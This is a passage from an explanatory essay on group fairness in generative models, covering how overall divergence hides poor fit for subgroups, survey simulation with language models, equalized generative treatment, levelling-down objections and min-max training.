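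Vérine gives another example of how choosing a model by its overall fit can leave a group poorly fitted. The data form two groups along a line, and the chosen model is the member of a limited family of distributions with the lowest overall Jensen–Shannon divergence. Adding a penalty for the squared difference between the two groups' divergences, with a weight of 50, reduced that penalty to zero to four decimal places. The family therefore already contained a model with nearly equal divergences for the two groups, but minimising the overall divergence gave no particular reason to select it.

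Both examples depend on the model being too simple. If the biography model could use separate proportions of athletes for women and men, maximum likelihood would set each one correctly, given enough data, and both group divergences would be zero. Large image and text generators are far more flexible than these models, so one can't assume that they fit small groups badly for the same reason. But even if a model is flexible enough to fit every group well, training may not find that fit.

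Research on prediction suggests that models can take longer to learn the features of minorities. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyse how a model learns from a majority and a minority that differ in size and in how much their data vary. They show that standard training can lead to "stereotypical" predictors, which neglect features specific to the minority, and that a predictor trained on everyone's data can be very close to a stereotypical one. They also derive a minimum amount of additional training needed to get beyond the stereotypical predictor, and illustrate their results with neural networks that classify images and tabular data.

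Bachoc and colleagues studied models that predict labels, and their results may not hold for models that generate faces or biographies. If generators learn in a similar order, a developer who stops training when the overall loss levels off may stop before the model has learned what distinguishes the minority.

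## When group errors cancel: outputs that do not reveal the group

The pronouns in a biography show whether its subject is a woman or a man, but many outputs do not reveal the group. If a survey asks people whether there are enough buses where they live, a yes could come from someone in any group. The rule that the overall divergence is the average of the group divergences assumes that each output belongs to only one group, so it fails when we compare such answers without knowing who gave them. Errors in different groups can then offset each other, so the overall divergence can be zero even though the model is wrong about every group.

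### An example with two groups

Suppose that half of a population lives in cities and half in villages. In the cities, 80% of people say that there are enough buses, but only 20% of villagers do. A model that simulates the survey gets the groups the wrong way round, so 20% of its city dwellers and 80% of its villagers say yes. Overall, half of the answers are yes in both the real survey and the simulation, so every f-divergence between them is zero. Within each group, the KL divergence is

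0.8 · log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.8) = 0.6 · log 4

This is 1.2 bits, or 0.83 with natural logarithms. A transport planner who relied on the simulation would know how many people want more buses, but would send the buses to the cities.

Errors can also cancel without a swap. A model could give both groups the population average, or it could exaggerate the difference between them.

| Simulation | Yes, cities | Yes, villages | Yes, overall | KL in each group (bits) | Total variation in each group |
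|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped | 20% | 80% | 50% | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Flattened | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Exaggerated | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

When groups differ in size, a small error in the large group can cancel a much larger one in the small group. If villagers made up 5% of the population and the model overstated their rate of yes answers by 60 percentage points, it would only have to understate everyone else's by about 3 points for the overall rate to be correct.

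### Why the overall divergence is at most the average

When the model matches the target's group proportions, the overall probability of an answer x is P(x) = Σₐ πₐPₐ(x) in the target and Q(x) = Σₐ πₐQₐ(x) in the model. Only one group contributes to each sum for a biography, but several usually contribute for a survey answer, and the convexity of f then determines how their errors combine.

1. Of all the simulated people who give answer x, a fraction πₐQₐ(x)/Q(x) belong to group a. These fractions add up to 1.
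2. The overall ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the average of the group ratios Pₐ(x)/Qₐ(x), with these fractions as weights.
3. Because f is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values.
4. Multiplying by Q(x) and adding up over all answers gives

D(P‖Q) ≤ Σₐ πₐ · D(Pₐ‖Qₐ)

Information theorists call this property joint convexity. In the swapped simulation, 20% of those who say yes live in cities, where the ratio for a yes is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The other 80% live in villages, where the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The average ratio is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, the same as for a perfect model.

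The two sides are equal if, for every output, the ratio is the same in all the groups that produce it. This is always true when each output can come from only one group, so the earlier rule is a special case.

Dividing the overall divergence by a group's share therefore no longer gives an upper limit on that group's divergence, so a small overall value sets no useful limit on the error in any group. But if the group proportions match, at least one group's divergence must be as high as the overall divergence, so a large overall value still shows that some group has a large error.

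### Comparing answers and group labels together

The earlier rule holds again if one compares pairs of an answer and the respondent's group, because a pair such as "villager, yes" can come from only one group. In the swapped simulation, the pairs city–yes, city–no, village–yes and village–no have probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 in the target, and 0.10, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10 in the model. The KL divergence between these two distributions is 1.2 bits, which equals the average of the group divergences.

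By the chain rule for KL, the divergence of the group-answer pairs equals the divergence of the answers alone plus the average divergence of the groups given each answer. Here the first term is zero, so the second accounts for all 1.2 bits. For example, 80% of the real people who say yes live in cities, compared with 20% of the simulated ones.

People who simulate surveys usually have the group labels already, because they tell the model what kind of person to imitate. If they compare only the totals, they discard them.

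### Surveys answered by language models

To simulate a survey, a researcher describes a person in a prompt, asks a language model to answer as that person would, and repeats this for many people. The method, often called silicon sampling, can reduce months of fieldwork to days. Researchers typically validate it by comparing the simulated totals for each question with the totals from a human survey.

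Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, point out that a simulation can reproduce a population mean and still be wrong for every subgroup if the errors offset each other. They suggest this may happen because a model has learned national results from published polls but not how groups differ, which would produce something like the flattened simulation in the table. They also expect larger errors for people about whom there is little training data, such as older people and those on low incomes.

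One example is an electricity supplier that wants a tariff to move electric-car charging to hours when renewable power is plentiful. A simulation might predict the total shift correctly but overstate how much tenants and low-income households would shift. The supplier could then adopt a tariff that mainly benefits households with a charger at home.

To catch such failures, they propose making several comparisons with human data within each subgroup:

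- Location: whether the group's average answer, or the share choosing each answer, is correct.
- Spread: whether members of the group disagree with one another as much as real members do.
- Response process: whether changes in wording or question order affect the simulated answers as they affect people's.
- Structure: whether answers to different questions are related as they are among real people.
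- Behaviour: whether the simulation predicts what members of the group do, such as when they charge their cars.

Researchers who test an intervention also want to know whether its effect on each group matches its effect on people. They should choose the groups before seeing any results and report the worst group's result alongside the average, although a group with only thirty human respondents can't support a strong conclusion.

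A group divergence reflects differences in both the average and the spread, because it compares the full distributions of answers within a group. If half of a group strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, a model that gives only neutral answers for that group matches the average, but the total variation distance between its answers and the real ones is 1, the highest possible value.

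Four of the seven authors are founders or employees of Artificial Societies, a company that sells simulated audiences, and the company paid for the other three's working time. They disclose this, and their checklist asks other researchers to disclose similar ties. The point about offsetting errors is arithmetic and doesn't depend on who funded it. The funding matters more for the standard a simulation must meet, because they let each researcher set the acceptable error in advance. They present no new data, so evidence that errors do cancel has to come from elsewhere.

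### The same answers assigned to different people

An experiment in *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) closely resembles the swapped example. It used two surveys of Americans: a 2019 Pew Research Center survey on economic inequality, with 1,000 respondents and 63 questions, and a 2023 International Social Survey Programme survey on national identity, with 1,513 respondents and 27 questions. For each respondent, a language model predicted the probability of every possible answer to a question. The model received either the respondent's own 15-field demographic profile, a randomly chosen respondent's profile, or no profile. In most tests, it also received eight of the respondent's own answers to other questions.

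They then compared pairs of groups, such as Catholics and atheists. In each survey, they selected about 1,270 differences that were at least 5 percentage points among the human respondents and too large to be explained by chance. A simulation counted as reproducing a difference if it showed one in the same direction that also met both criteria.

For seven models, they also ran the test without earlier answers, so that the profile was the only information about the respondent.

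| Survey and profile | Reduction in whole-sample error, compared with no profile (points) | Group differences reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, own profile | 10.2 | 40% |
| Inequality, random profile | 10.2 | 1% |
| National identity, own profile | 7.9 | 34% |
| National identity, random profile | 8.1 | 1% |

The whole-sample error here is total variation in percentage points. Shuffling the profiles barely changes it because the model produces almost the same collection of answers but assigns them to different people. Anyone who compared only the totals would rate the two simulations as equally good, although the shuffled one had lost nearly all the differences between groups.

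When the models were also given eight earlier answers, a wrong profile could conflict with those answers, and the conflict was sometimes visible in the totals. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a commercial OpenAI model, the correct profile reduced the whole-sample error by 2.5 points and a random profile reduced it by 0.8. But for most of the eleven open-weight models in the main test, the correct profile had no clear advantage in the totals.

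Cancellation did not make these eleven models look accurate overall. Given earlier answers but no profile, the models had whole-sample errors of between 22 and 51 points. Adding the correct profile reduced the error by less than a point in the median model. Wang and colleagues report how much profiles changed the subgroup errors, but not how large those errors were. Because the error measure is jointly convex, the average subgroup error, weighted by each group's share, must be at least as large as the whole-sample error if the groups cover the whole sample.

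### Errors in totals and in subgroups

Morris tested simulated polls in *Synthetic Sampling Report*, published by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. The average whole-sample error ranged from 4 to 23 points, depending on the language model, and the average error across demographic subgroups was 8 points. If the most accurate model was also off by about 8 points within subgroups, roughly half of that error disappeared in the whole-sample result. Some of the subgroup error may be chance, because each subgroup has fewer human respondents than the whole sample.

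If a simulation moves each group's answers towards an even split, the groups' errors can partly cancel. For example, when most Democrats oppose a policy and most Republicans support it, the simulation makes Democrats too favourable and Republicans not favourable enough.

Totals are not always accurate either. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, using a newer model and adding data on voter turnout and attitudes did not reliably improve accuracy, and one estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, found that simulated samples failed to reproduce human answers, on non-political questions as well as political ones.

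Simulations did best on questions that pollsters ask often. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, simulated results came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. This fits the suggestion by Kutzner and colleagues that models learn totals from published polls. It also means a familiar polling question is a poor test of a simulation, because the total may be right even if the model represents the groups poorly.

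Verasight advises researchers to treat simulated answers as exploratory and to rely on human surveys for decisions and subgroup estimates. It sells such surveys, so it would benefit if customers took this advice.

### Differences that shrink, reverse or grow

Even when given the correct profile and eight earlier answers, the models in *Necessary for What?* made groups look too similar. The differences between groups in the models' answers were typically about a fifth as large as the real ones, and the models missed 55% of the differences altogether. In the inequality survey, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to think that the government should not prioritise reducing inequality. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

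About one in nine of the differences that the models detected pointed the wrong way. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government has no responsibility for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models showed atheists as more likely to say so. Reversals were especially common among differences by religion in the inequality survey (about a quarter of those detected) and by ethnic origin in the national identity survey (almost half).

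Pew researchers simulated survey participants with "digital twins" built from their profiles and earlier answers. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins estimated overall opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to give some answers almost unanimously, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

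The contrast may be due to how each team collected answers. Wang and colleagues used the probability of every answer, while Pew took one answer per simulated person. If a model assigns "yes" a 70% probability for every member of a group and always returns the more likely answer, the whole group answers "yes". The same model can therefore appear to flatten or exaggerate group differences depending on how researchers collect its answers, and in either case the errors can cancel in the total.

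### Where simulations fit groups well

In the inequality survey, the median model reproduced 76% of the group differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. Wang and colleagues describe this split as exploratory. In the models' answers, differences by household income were typically 71% of their real size, and every model reproduced a large income difference in who has a retirement account.

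Larger models also did better. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, reproduced 60% of all the differences in the inequality survey, and its differences were typically 85% of the real size. A simple regression fitted to other respondents' answers reproduced 82%, so the available information allowed better group estimates than any of the language models gave. But the regression needs human answers to the same question, and people often simulate surveys because they don't have any.

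A good fit by income doesn't show that a model represents individual respondents accurately. People with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. The median model was mostly responding to the income stated in the prompt. When the researchers shuffled the profiles, its answers differed by 51 points between people whose prompts stated these two incomes, but by only 2 points between people who actually had them.

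This may be good enough for estimating a labelled group, because a group's divergence depends only on its answers as a whole. It is less reassuring for groups that the prompt leaves out. With a ten-field profile that omitted religion, the median model reproduced 13% of religious differences, down from 23%.

More detailed descriptions of the simulated people might help. In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) had a language model write life stories based on real users' posts on the social network Bluesky. They selected stories to match the demographic make-up of two Pew surveys and had models answer the survey questions as these characters. They compared this method with Anthology, an earlier one in which a language model invents the life stories.

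They measured error with the Wasserstein distance and calculated the gap between the best- and worst-modelled groups in each demographic category. The gap was smaller than Anthology's in four of five categories, including gender (0.17 compared with 0.22) and income (0.25 compared with 0.28).

The overall distance was still 0.35 in one survey and 0.38 in the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.08 for a human baseline. The Wasserstein distance is also jointly convex, because correcting each group's answers separately is one way of correcting the total. The groups' average distance, weighted by share, therefore can't be lower than the overall distance. Even with narrower gaps, the groups were on average still far from their real answers.

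## Whether groups should be modelled equally well, or the worst-off group as well as possible

One way to protect groups from poor modelling is to fit every group equally well. Another is to make the fit of the worst-modelled group as good as possible. Both aims lead to the same result for some models, but for others, equality requires making one group's fit worse without improving any other group's. The aims can sound alike, and in a summary for general readers, Vérine and colleagues define fairness as comparable quality for every group, then recommend training that concentrates on the group with the worst quality.

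The difference is easiest to see with outputs such as biographies. For these, the overall divergence is the weighted average of the group divergences when the proportions match.

### Equalized generative treatment

Vérine and colleagues call their requirement equalized generative treatment (EGT). A model satisfies it with tolerance δ if

|D(Pₐ‖Qₐ) − D(P_b‖Q_b)| ≤ δ, for every pair of groups a and b.

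In other words, the conditional divergence imbalance, which is the difference between the largest and the smallest group divergence, is at most δ.

They argue for EGT because a model can have matched or equal proportions and still model one group badly, whereas EGT compares the groups' divergences directly. The model in the first table of biographies has perfect proportions, but its KL is 0.208 bits for women and 0 for men, so it fails EGT at any tolerance below 0.208.

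Whether a model satisfies EGT can depend on which divergence is used. Suppose that half of the women in the target are athletes, but three quarters of the women the model writes about are. A quarter of the men in the target are athletes, but the model never writes about a male athlete. Total variation is 0.25 for both groups, so the model satisfies EGT exactly. Under KL divergence it fails at every tolerance, because the divergence is 0.208 bits for women and infinite for men.

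EGT also does not specify how well a model should fit the groups. A model can satisfy it while fitting every group equally badly or generating the groups in the wrong proportions, so EGT makes sense only in combination with other requirements.

### The best model for each group, recombined

To work out the downside of EGT, Vérine and colleagues compare real models with an ideal in which developers could fit each group separately. The very simple biography model from earlier has to use the same proportion of athletes for everyone, although 60% of the men and 30% of the women in the target are athletes. It can fit the men perfectly by using 60% or the women perfectly by using 30%, but not both. In the ideal case, developers could take the men from the 60% version and the women from the 30% version.

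The conditional closure is the set of all such combinations. Each combines one within-group distribution Qₐ per group, possibly from different candidate models, in the group proportions of any candidate. If a model receives the group as an input and can treat each group separately, the closure may add nothing new.

Andrey and colleagues build such combinations in practice by training a separate generator on each group's records, then sampling from the generators in the estimated group proportions. Each generator learns from fewer records, which can make it less accurate, especially for a small group. The closure does not account for this difficulty, because it includes everything that a kind of model can express, whether or not the model could learn it from the available data.

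Now suppose that all the candidates have the same group shares as the target. Let Q\* be the distribution in the closure with the lowest overall divergence. Vérine and colleagues prove that every candidate Q that satisfies EGT with tolerance δ has

D(P‖Q) ≥ maxₐ D(Pₐ‖Q\*ₐ) − δ.

D(Pₐ‖Q\*ₐ) is the lowest achievable divergence for group a. The overall divergence of an EGT model is therefore at least the lowest achievable divergence for the hardest group, minus the tolerance. The paper's proof is by contradiction, but a direct proof is shorter.

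1. Let w be the hardest group, meaning the one with the highest best achievable divergence. If Q fitted w better than Q\* does, one could replace that part of Q\* with the corresponding part of Q. The result would be in the closure and have a lower overall divergence than Q\*, which is impossible. So D(P_w‖Q_w) ≥ D(P_w‖Q\*_w).
2. By EGT, every other group's divergence under Q is at least D(P_w‖Q_w) − δ.
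3. The overall divergence is an average of the group divergences, so it is also at least D(P_w‖Q_w) − δ.
4. By step 1, this is at least D(P_w‖Q\*_w) − δ.

We can raise the limit slightly. The tolerance doesn't reduce group w's own divergence, so we need to subtract only (1 − π_w)δ, where π_w is that group's share.

### The cost of equality

Suppose one group makes up 90% of the population and another 10%, and their lowest achievable divergences are 0.1 and 0.5. If the developer can fit each group separately, the lowest possible overall divergence is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. The small group's divergence cannot go below 0.5, so making the two exactly equal means raising the large group's to at least 0.5, which raises the overall divergence to at least 0.5 as well.

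| Tolerance | Large group | Small group | Lowest overall divergence | Limit in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The small group's divergence is the same in every row. A stricter tolerance changes only how badly the model represents the other 90%. If these are KL divergences in bits and half of the large group are athletes, the model could write about athletes 68% of the time at a divergence of 0.1 and 85% of the time at a divergence of 0.5.

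Requiring equal divergence across groups raises the overall divergence most when the group that is hardest to model is small. If the group with a best achievable divergence of 0.5 made up 90% of the population, the lowest overall divergence would be 0.46, and exact equality would raise it only to 0.50.

Vérine and colleagues conclude from the theorem that enforcing EGT helps minimise the highest group divergence. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone, which only establishes how high the overall divergence must be. A model with a divergence of 3 in every group also satisfies EGT. The conclusion holds if the developer also minimises the overall divergence. When the group divergences are exactly equal and the group proportions match, the overall divergence equals each group's divergence, so reducing one reduces them all.

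For the model with a single proportion of athletes, the theorem gives no useful limit. The closure contains a perfect fit for both groups, so the theorem implies only that the overall divergence is at least −δ, which is true of any model. The theorem is informative when a kind of model can't represent some group well even on its own.

### The levelling-down objection

Making one group worse off for the sake of equality, without benefiting anyone, is a standard problem in moral philosophy. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, considers the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. If this view is right, the disappearance of inequality must be in one way an improvement, however it happens. A natural disaster that reduced the better-off to the level of everyone else would be in one way welcome, although it helped nobody. So would blinding everyone who can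 see, in a world where some people are blind. Parfit calls the appeal to such cases the levelling-down objection.

Parfit argues that critics of egalitarianism must show that there is nothing good about levelling down. Showing that it would be wrong is not enough, because most egalitarians also care about how well off people are and can agree that blinding people would be terrible overall.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, find levelling down in programs that classify people. They imagine a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers start with the Black patients about whom the system is least certain and move some of them from low risk to high risk. This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually, moving more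 Black patients would cause too many false alarms, but a gap between the groups remains. The developers can still equalise the detection rates by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, standard methods tend to do this because requiring equal rates doesn't specify what the rate should be, so developers choose the most accurate classifier that meets the requirement. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions, so the most accurate way to equalise the rates is to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. They observed this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They also cite a study of computer vision by Zietlow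 and colleagues, in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate in every group. Reports often give only the gap between groups, so readers can't tell which group's rate fell.

Mittelstadt and colleagues still regard such gaps as a useful warning that a system may be harming groups differently, but they reject choosing a model by the gap. They propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for each group instead. For a generative model, the equivalent would be a maximum divergence for each group. The model with divergences of 0.1 and 0.5 would pass if the maximum were 0.5 but fail if it were 0.3. In the second case, making the fit worse for the large group would not help, so the developer would need more data or a better kind of model.

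Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, traces the objection's appeal to the idea that one situation can't be worse than another if it is worse for no one. He rejects this idea because it conflicts with other beliefs that many people hold. For example, a world in which vicious people flourish as much as decent ones seems unjust in one respect, even though nobody would be better off if the vicious fared badly. If an outcome can be unjust without being worse for anyone, inequality can be bad without being worse for anyone. Temkin accepts that a world in which everyone is blind is in one respect better than one in which only some people are, but he would not blind anybody, because equality is only one of the things that matter. He also mentions a more limited view, on which equality has value only in some circumstances.

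Parfit describes another way to avoid the problem, which is to hold that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. On this view, the small group in the example could object if the developer could improve its fit and didn't, but it would have no claim to have the large group's fit made worse.

The objection also assumes, as Temkin notes, that levelling down benefits nobody. This may be false when groups compete. If an employer trains a hiring program on synthetic CVs, more accurate data about men could help men at the expense of women who want the same jobs. Making the men's data less accurate might benefit those women. It is harder to see who would benefit if a developer added noise to pictures of men in a collection of stock photographs.

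None of these replies supports equality at any price, which is what exact EGT requires. Vérine and colleagues also consider an objective that weighs equality against fit:

D(P‖Q) + λ · Σ |D(Pₐ‖Qₐ) − D(P_b‖Q_b)|

The sum counts each pair of groups twice, once in each order. So in the example with shares of 90% and 10%, raising the large group's divergence by 0.01 adds 0.009 to the overall divergence and takes 0.02λ off the penalty. The best model therefore has divergences of 0.1 for the large group and 0.5 for the small group if λ is below 0.45, and 0.5 for both if λ is above 0.45. The choice of λ corresponds to Parfit's distinction between Moderates, who think inequality is bad but never bad enough to justify a loss that helps no one, and Strong Egalitarians, who think it is sometimes bad enough.

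Vérine and colleagues did not train large models with this penalty. The usual methods of estimating an f-divergence during training give only an upper or a lower bound, but controlling the difference between two divergences requires both.

### Minimising the highest group divergence

They turned instead to min–max training, which aims for

min over Q of maxₐ D(Pₐ‖Qₐ).

In the example where the best achievable divergences are 0.1 and 0.5, no model can bring the larger divergence below 0.5. A model that achieves both values is therefore min–max optimal, even though it fails EGT at any tolerance below 0.4.

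However, a model with 0.5 in both groups is also min–max optimal, because the objective depends only on the highest value. A developer who wants to avoid levelling down needs a further rule, such as choosing the optimal model with the lowest overall divergence. The same question arises for the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which the acceptability of an inequality depends on its effect on the worst-off. Temkin points out that one version of the principle allows some gains to the better-off even when the worst-off gain nothing.

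The two aims lead to the same model when a single model can fit one group better only by fitting another worse. In the example with a single proportion of athletes, where 90% of the biographies are about men, min–max training moves that proportion towards the proportion of athletes in the women's biographies.

| Training | Athletes in the output | KL, women (bits) | KL, men (bits) | KL, overall (bits) |
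|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 57% | 0.214 | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| Min–max | 45% | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Lowering the proportion of athletes improves the women's fit until the two divergences are equal. Lowering it further would make the men the worst-modelled group, so the min–max optimum also satisfies EGT exactly. The levelling-down objection doesn't apply here, because the women's fit can improve only if the men's gets worse. The change improves the fit by 0.147 bits for a tenth of the population, worsens it by 0.064 bits for everyone else, and nearly triples the overall KL, so adopting it requires a judgement about whether the women's gain justifies the men's loss.

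Language models show similar competition between groups. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained models on restaurant reviews mixed with news, keeping the number of review sentences at 500,000 while adding more and more news. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, which means its uncertainty about each word was roughly that of a choice among 32 equally likely words. When reviews made up only a tenth of the training text, perplexity rose to 43. Since the number of review sentences was fixed, a lack of review data can't explain the increase. But a model trained on 70% reviews did better on reviews than one trained on reviews alone, so groups in a shared model can also benefit from each other's data.

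Min–max training gives the worst-modelled group absolute priority. It ranks a divergence of 0.49 in both groups above 0.1 in the large group and 0.5 in the small one, although the small group would gain only 0.01 and the other 90% would lose 0.39. Parfit's main alternative to equality, the Priority View, is less extreme. It gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh it. The weight depends on how badly off the recipient is in absolute terms, not relative to other people. Parfit likens this to altitude, since people high on a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down.

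Oren and colleagues use an objective that can give the worst-off group less priority than min–max does. They minimise the average loss under the worst mixture of topics in which no topic's weight exceeds its normal share divided by a number α. If α is 1, the weights are the normal shares. If α is 0.2, a group with a share of 10% can have a weight of at most 0.5. The model with divergences of 0.1 and 0.5 then scores 0.30, which is better than the 0.49 scored by the model with 0.49 in both groups. If α is 0.1, all the weight can fall on the small group, and the objective is the same as min–max.

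### How min–max training works

The algorithm that Vérine and colleagues use needs a group label for every training example. It starts with a running average of zero for each group and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a small batch of examples and calculate the model's average loss on each group in it.
2. Update each group's running average to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the new loss.
3. Find the group with the highest running average.
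4. Adjust the model to reduce that group's loss on the current batch.

The running averages make the choice of group more stable. For the language models, a batch contained 64 biographies, typically around 16 of them about women. A few unusual biographies could make the women's loss in one batch much higher or lower than normal. In the running average, a single batch has a weight of only a tenth at first, and less than a twentieth seven steps later.

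Diffusion models need a further change because they train at many noise levels, from almost clean images to almost pure noise, and the group with the higher loss can differ between levels. Errors at different levels can also cause different faults in the finished images. The algorithm therefore keeps a separate running average for each combination of group and noise level, chooses the worst group at each level, and adds up the chosen losses before it adjusts the model. If it chose one group for all levels, it would ignore the other group even at levels where that group's loss was higher.

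In step 4, the other groups' examples have no influence, so those groups can get worse until one of them has the highest loss. Oren and colleagues reduced this risk in their own algorithm by giving every topic at least a tenth of its normal weight.

### Why the loss can point to the wrong group

The algorithm compares losses because it can't observe divergences directly. For a language model, the loss on an example x is −log Q(x), known as the log-loss. If we consider only the model's distribution within group a, the average log-loss is

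H(Pₐ) + KL(Pₐ‖Qₐ).

Here H(Pₐ) is the entropy of the group's real data, which is the average log-loss that even a perfect model would have. It is higher for groups whose members are more varied. The entropy is constant when a developer fits a model to one fixed distribution, so it makes no difference there, but it can determine which group looks worst when an algorithm compares groups.

Suppose that group A has an entropy of 3.0 and a KL of 0.1, while group B has an entropy of 2.5 and a KL of 0.4. Their losses are 3.1 and 2.9. The algorithm trains on A, although the model fits A much better than B. Even as A improves, its loss can never fall below its entropy of 3.0, so the algorithm will not switch to B unless B's loss rises to at least 3.0, which requires a KL of at least 0.5.

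Diffusion models have a similar problem. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so even a perfect model makes errors when it removes the noise. These unavoidable errors are larger for a group whose photographs vary more.

Oren and colleagues corrected the log-loss by subtracting each topic's entropy, which leaves only a KL divergence. They could not calculate the entropies exactly, so they trained a simple model on each topic to predict each word from the one before, and used its log-loss as an estimate. This estimate is too high because the simple model is imperfect, but an error of the same size for every topic does not change which topic the algorithm chooses. If the estimates for A and B were both 0.4 too high, the corrected losses would be −0.3 and 0, and the algorithm would correctly choose B. If the estimate for B were instead 0.8 too high, its corrected loss would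 be −0.4 and the algorithm would choose A again.

In the experiments, training without the correction concentrated almost entirely on news, which has a higher entropy than restaurant reviews, and the model did poorly on reviews. When reviews made up a tenth of the training text, the correction brought perplexity on reviews 5.5 points below that of maximum likelihood, undoing half of the 11-point increase caused by adding news. The model had no labels separating reviews from news, only ten topics that another program had found.

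Vérine and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for min–max training, but their published algorithm compares the groups' losses without subtracting an estimate of entropy. They acknowledge that equal training losses do not guarantee EGT. In their experiments, min–max training still narrowed most of the gaps in precision and recall, though results for the best-modelled group sometimes got worse.

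Group shares can also distort the comparison. If the model isn't told which group to write about, its log-loss on an example from group a includes an extra log(1/qₐ), where qₐ is the group's share of the output. This adds 3.32 bits for a group with a 10% share, but only 0.15 bits for one with a 90% share. Subtracting the entropy doesn't remove this term, so min–max training also pushes the groups towards equal shares. In an example by Oren and colleagues, which uses a tiny language of six sentences, reviews make up 10% of the text and news 90%, but their corrected objective leads to a model that produces both equally often.

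A few bits are small compared with the total loss on a long text. Developers who want the proportions to match can restore them after training by rejection sampling, which Vérine and colleagues combine with min–max training.

### Equal losses relative to real data

Andrey and colleagues, who study synthetic tables of personal records, define fairness by how useful the records are for a chosen task, such as training a classifier. They define success by a chosen measure, such as the classifier's accuracy on real people in each group. The generator has no "disparate impact" if replacing real data with synthetic data changes this measure by the same amount for every group, within a tolerance τ.

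Suppose a classifier trained on real records is 90% accurate for men and 80% accurate for women. If training on synthetic records reduces these figures to 87% and 77%, both groups lose three points and the generator passes, even though the classifier is still less accurate for women. If the figures become 80% and 80%, the classifier is equally accurate for both groups, but the generator fails at any tolerance below ten points because accuracy fell by ten points for men and did not change for women.

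Subtracting the result obtained with real data serves much the same purpose as subtracting entropy, since both remove difficulties that the generator did not cause. KL divergence already includes such a subtraction, as it is the model's log-loss minus that of a perfect model. Andrey and colleagues also describe a version of their definition that compares the synthetic and real records within each group, which is close to EGT when KL is the measure.

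The classifier-based version can detect problems that EGT misses. The classifier learns from everyone's synthetic records at once, so if the generator produces too few women, accuracy for women may fall even if each woman's record is realistic. The result also depends on what the classifier is trained to predict, so a generator could pass for income and fail for illness.

The definition uses the real data as its baseline, so it doesn't count an inequality against the generator if real records produce the same one. It is also open to the levelling-down objection. If accuracy falls by one point for men and five for women, a developer could pass by making the men's records worse until accuracy for men falls by five too. A generator can fail without harming anyone. If synthetic records left accuracy for men at 90% and raised it for women from 80% to 84%, the changes would differ by four points,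 and the generator would fail under a tolerance of three.

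## The case for checking many overlapping groups

The approaches in the previous section, including equal divergences and min–max training, all start from a list of groups. Vérine and colleagues, for example, test only gender. But a model that fits women and men equally well can still fit older women badly, just as a good overall fit can hide a bad fit for women.

Suppose a model writes biographies that state the subject's gender and age. Older women, younger women, older men and younger men each make up a quarter of both the real biographies and the model's output. In the real biographies, half of each group are athletes. The model gets younger women and older men exactly right, but makes three quarters of each of the other two groups athletes. The table gives the KL divergences in bits.

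| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.208 | 0 | 0.104 |
| Younger | 0 | 0.208 | 0.104 |
| Both ages together | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.104 |

The model satisfies EGT exactly for gender and age separately, so an auditor would find the error only by checking combinations of the two.

Training data can be very scarce for combinations of demographic groups. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) used a large collection of chest X-rays in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, and the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 training images each. They point out that a collection can include elderly patients, Asian patients and female patients but no elderly Asian woman with a particular disease.

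One could apply EGT to every combination of attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case where 27 attributes produce over 7 billion combinations. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) rejects this approach for the same reason, and because each combination would have too few samples.

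### When a group and its parts need different things

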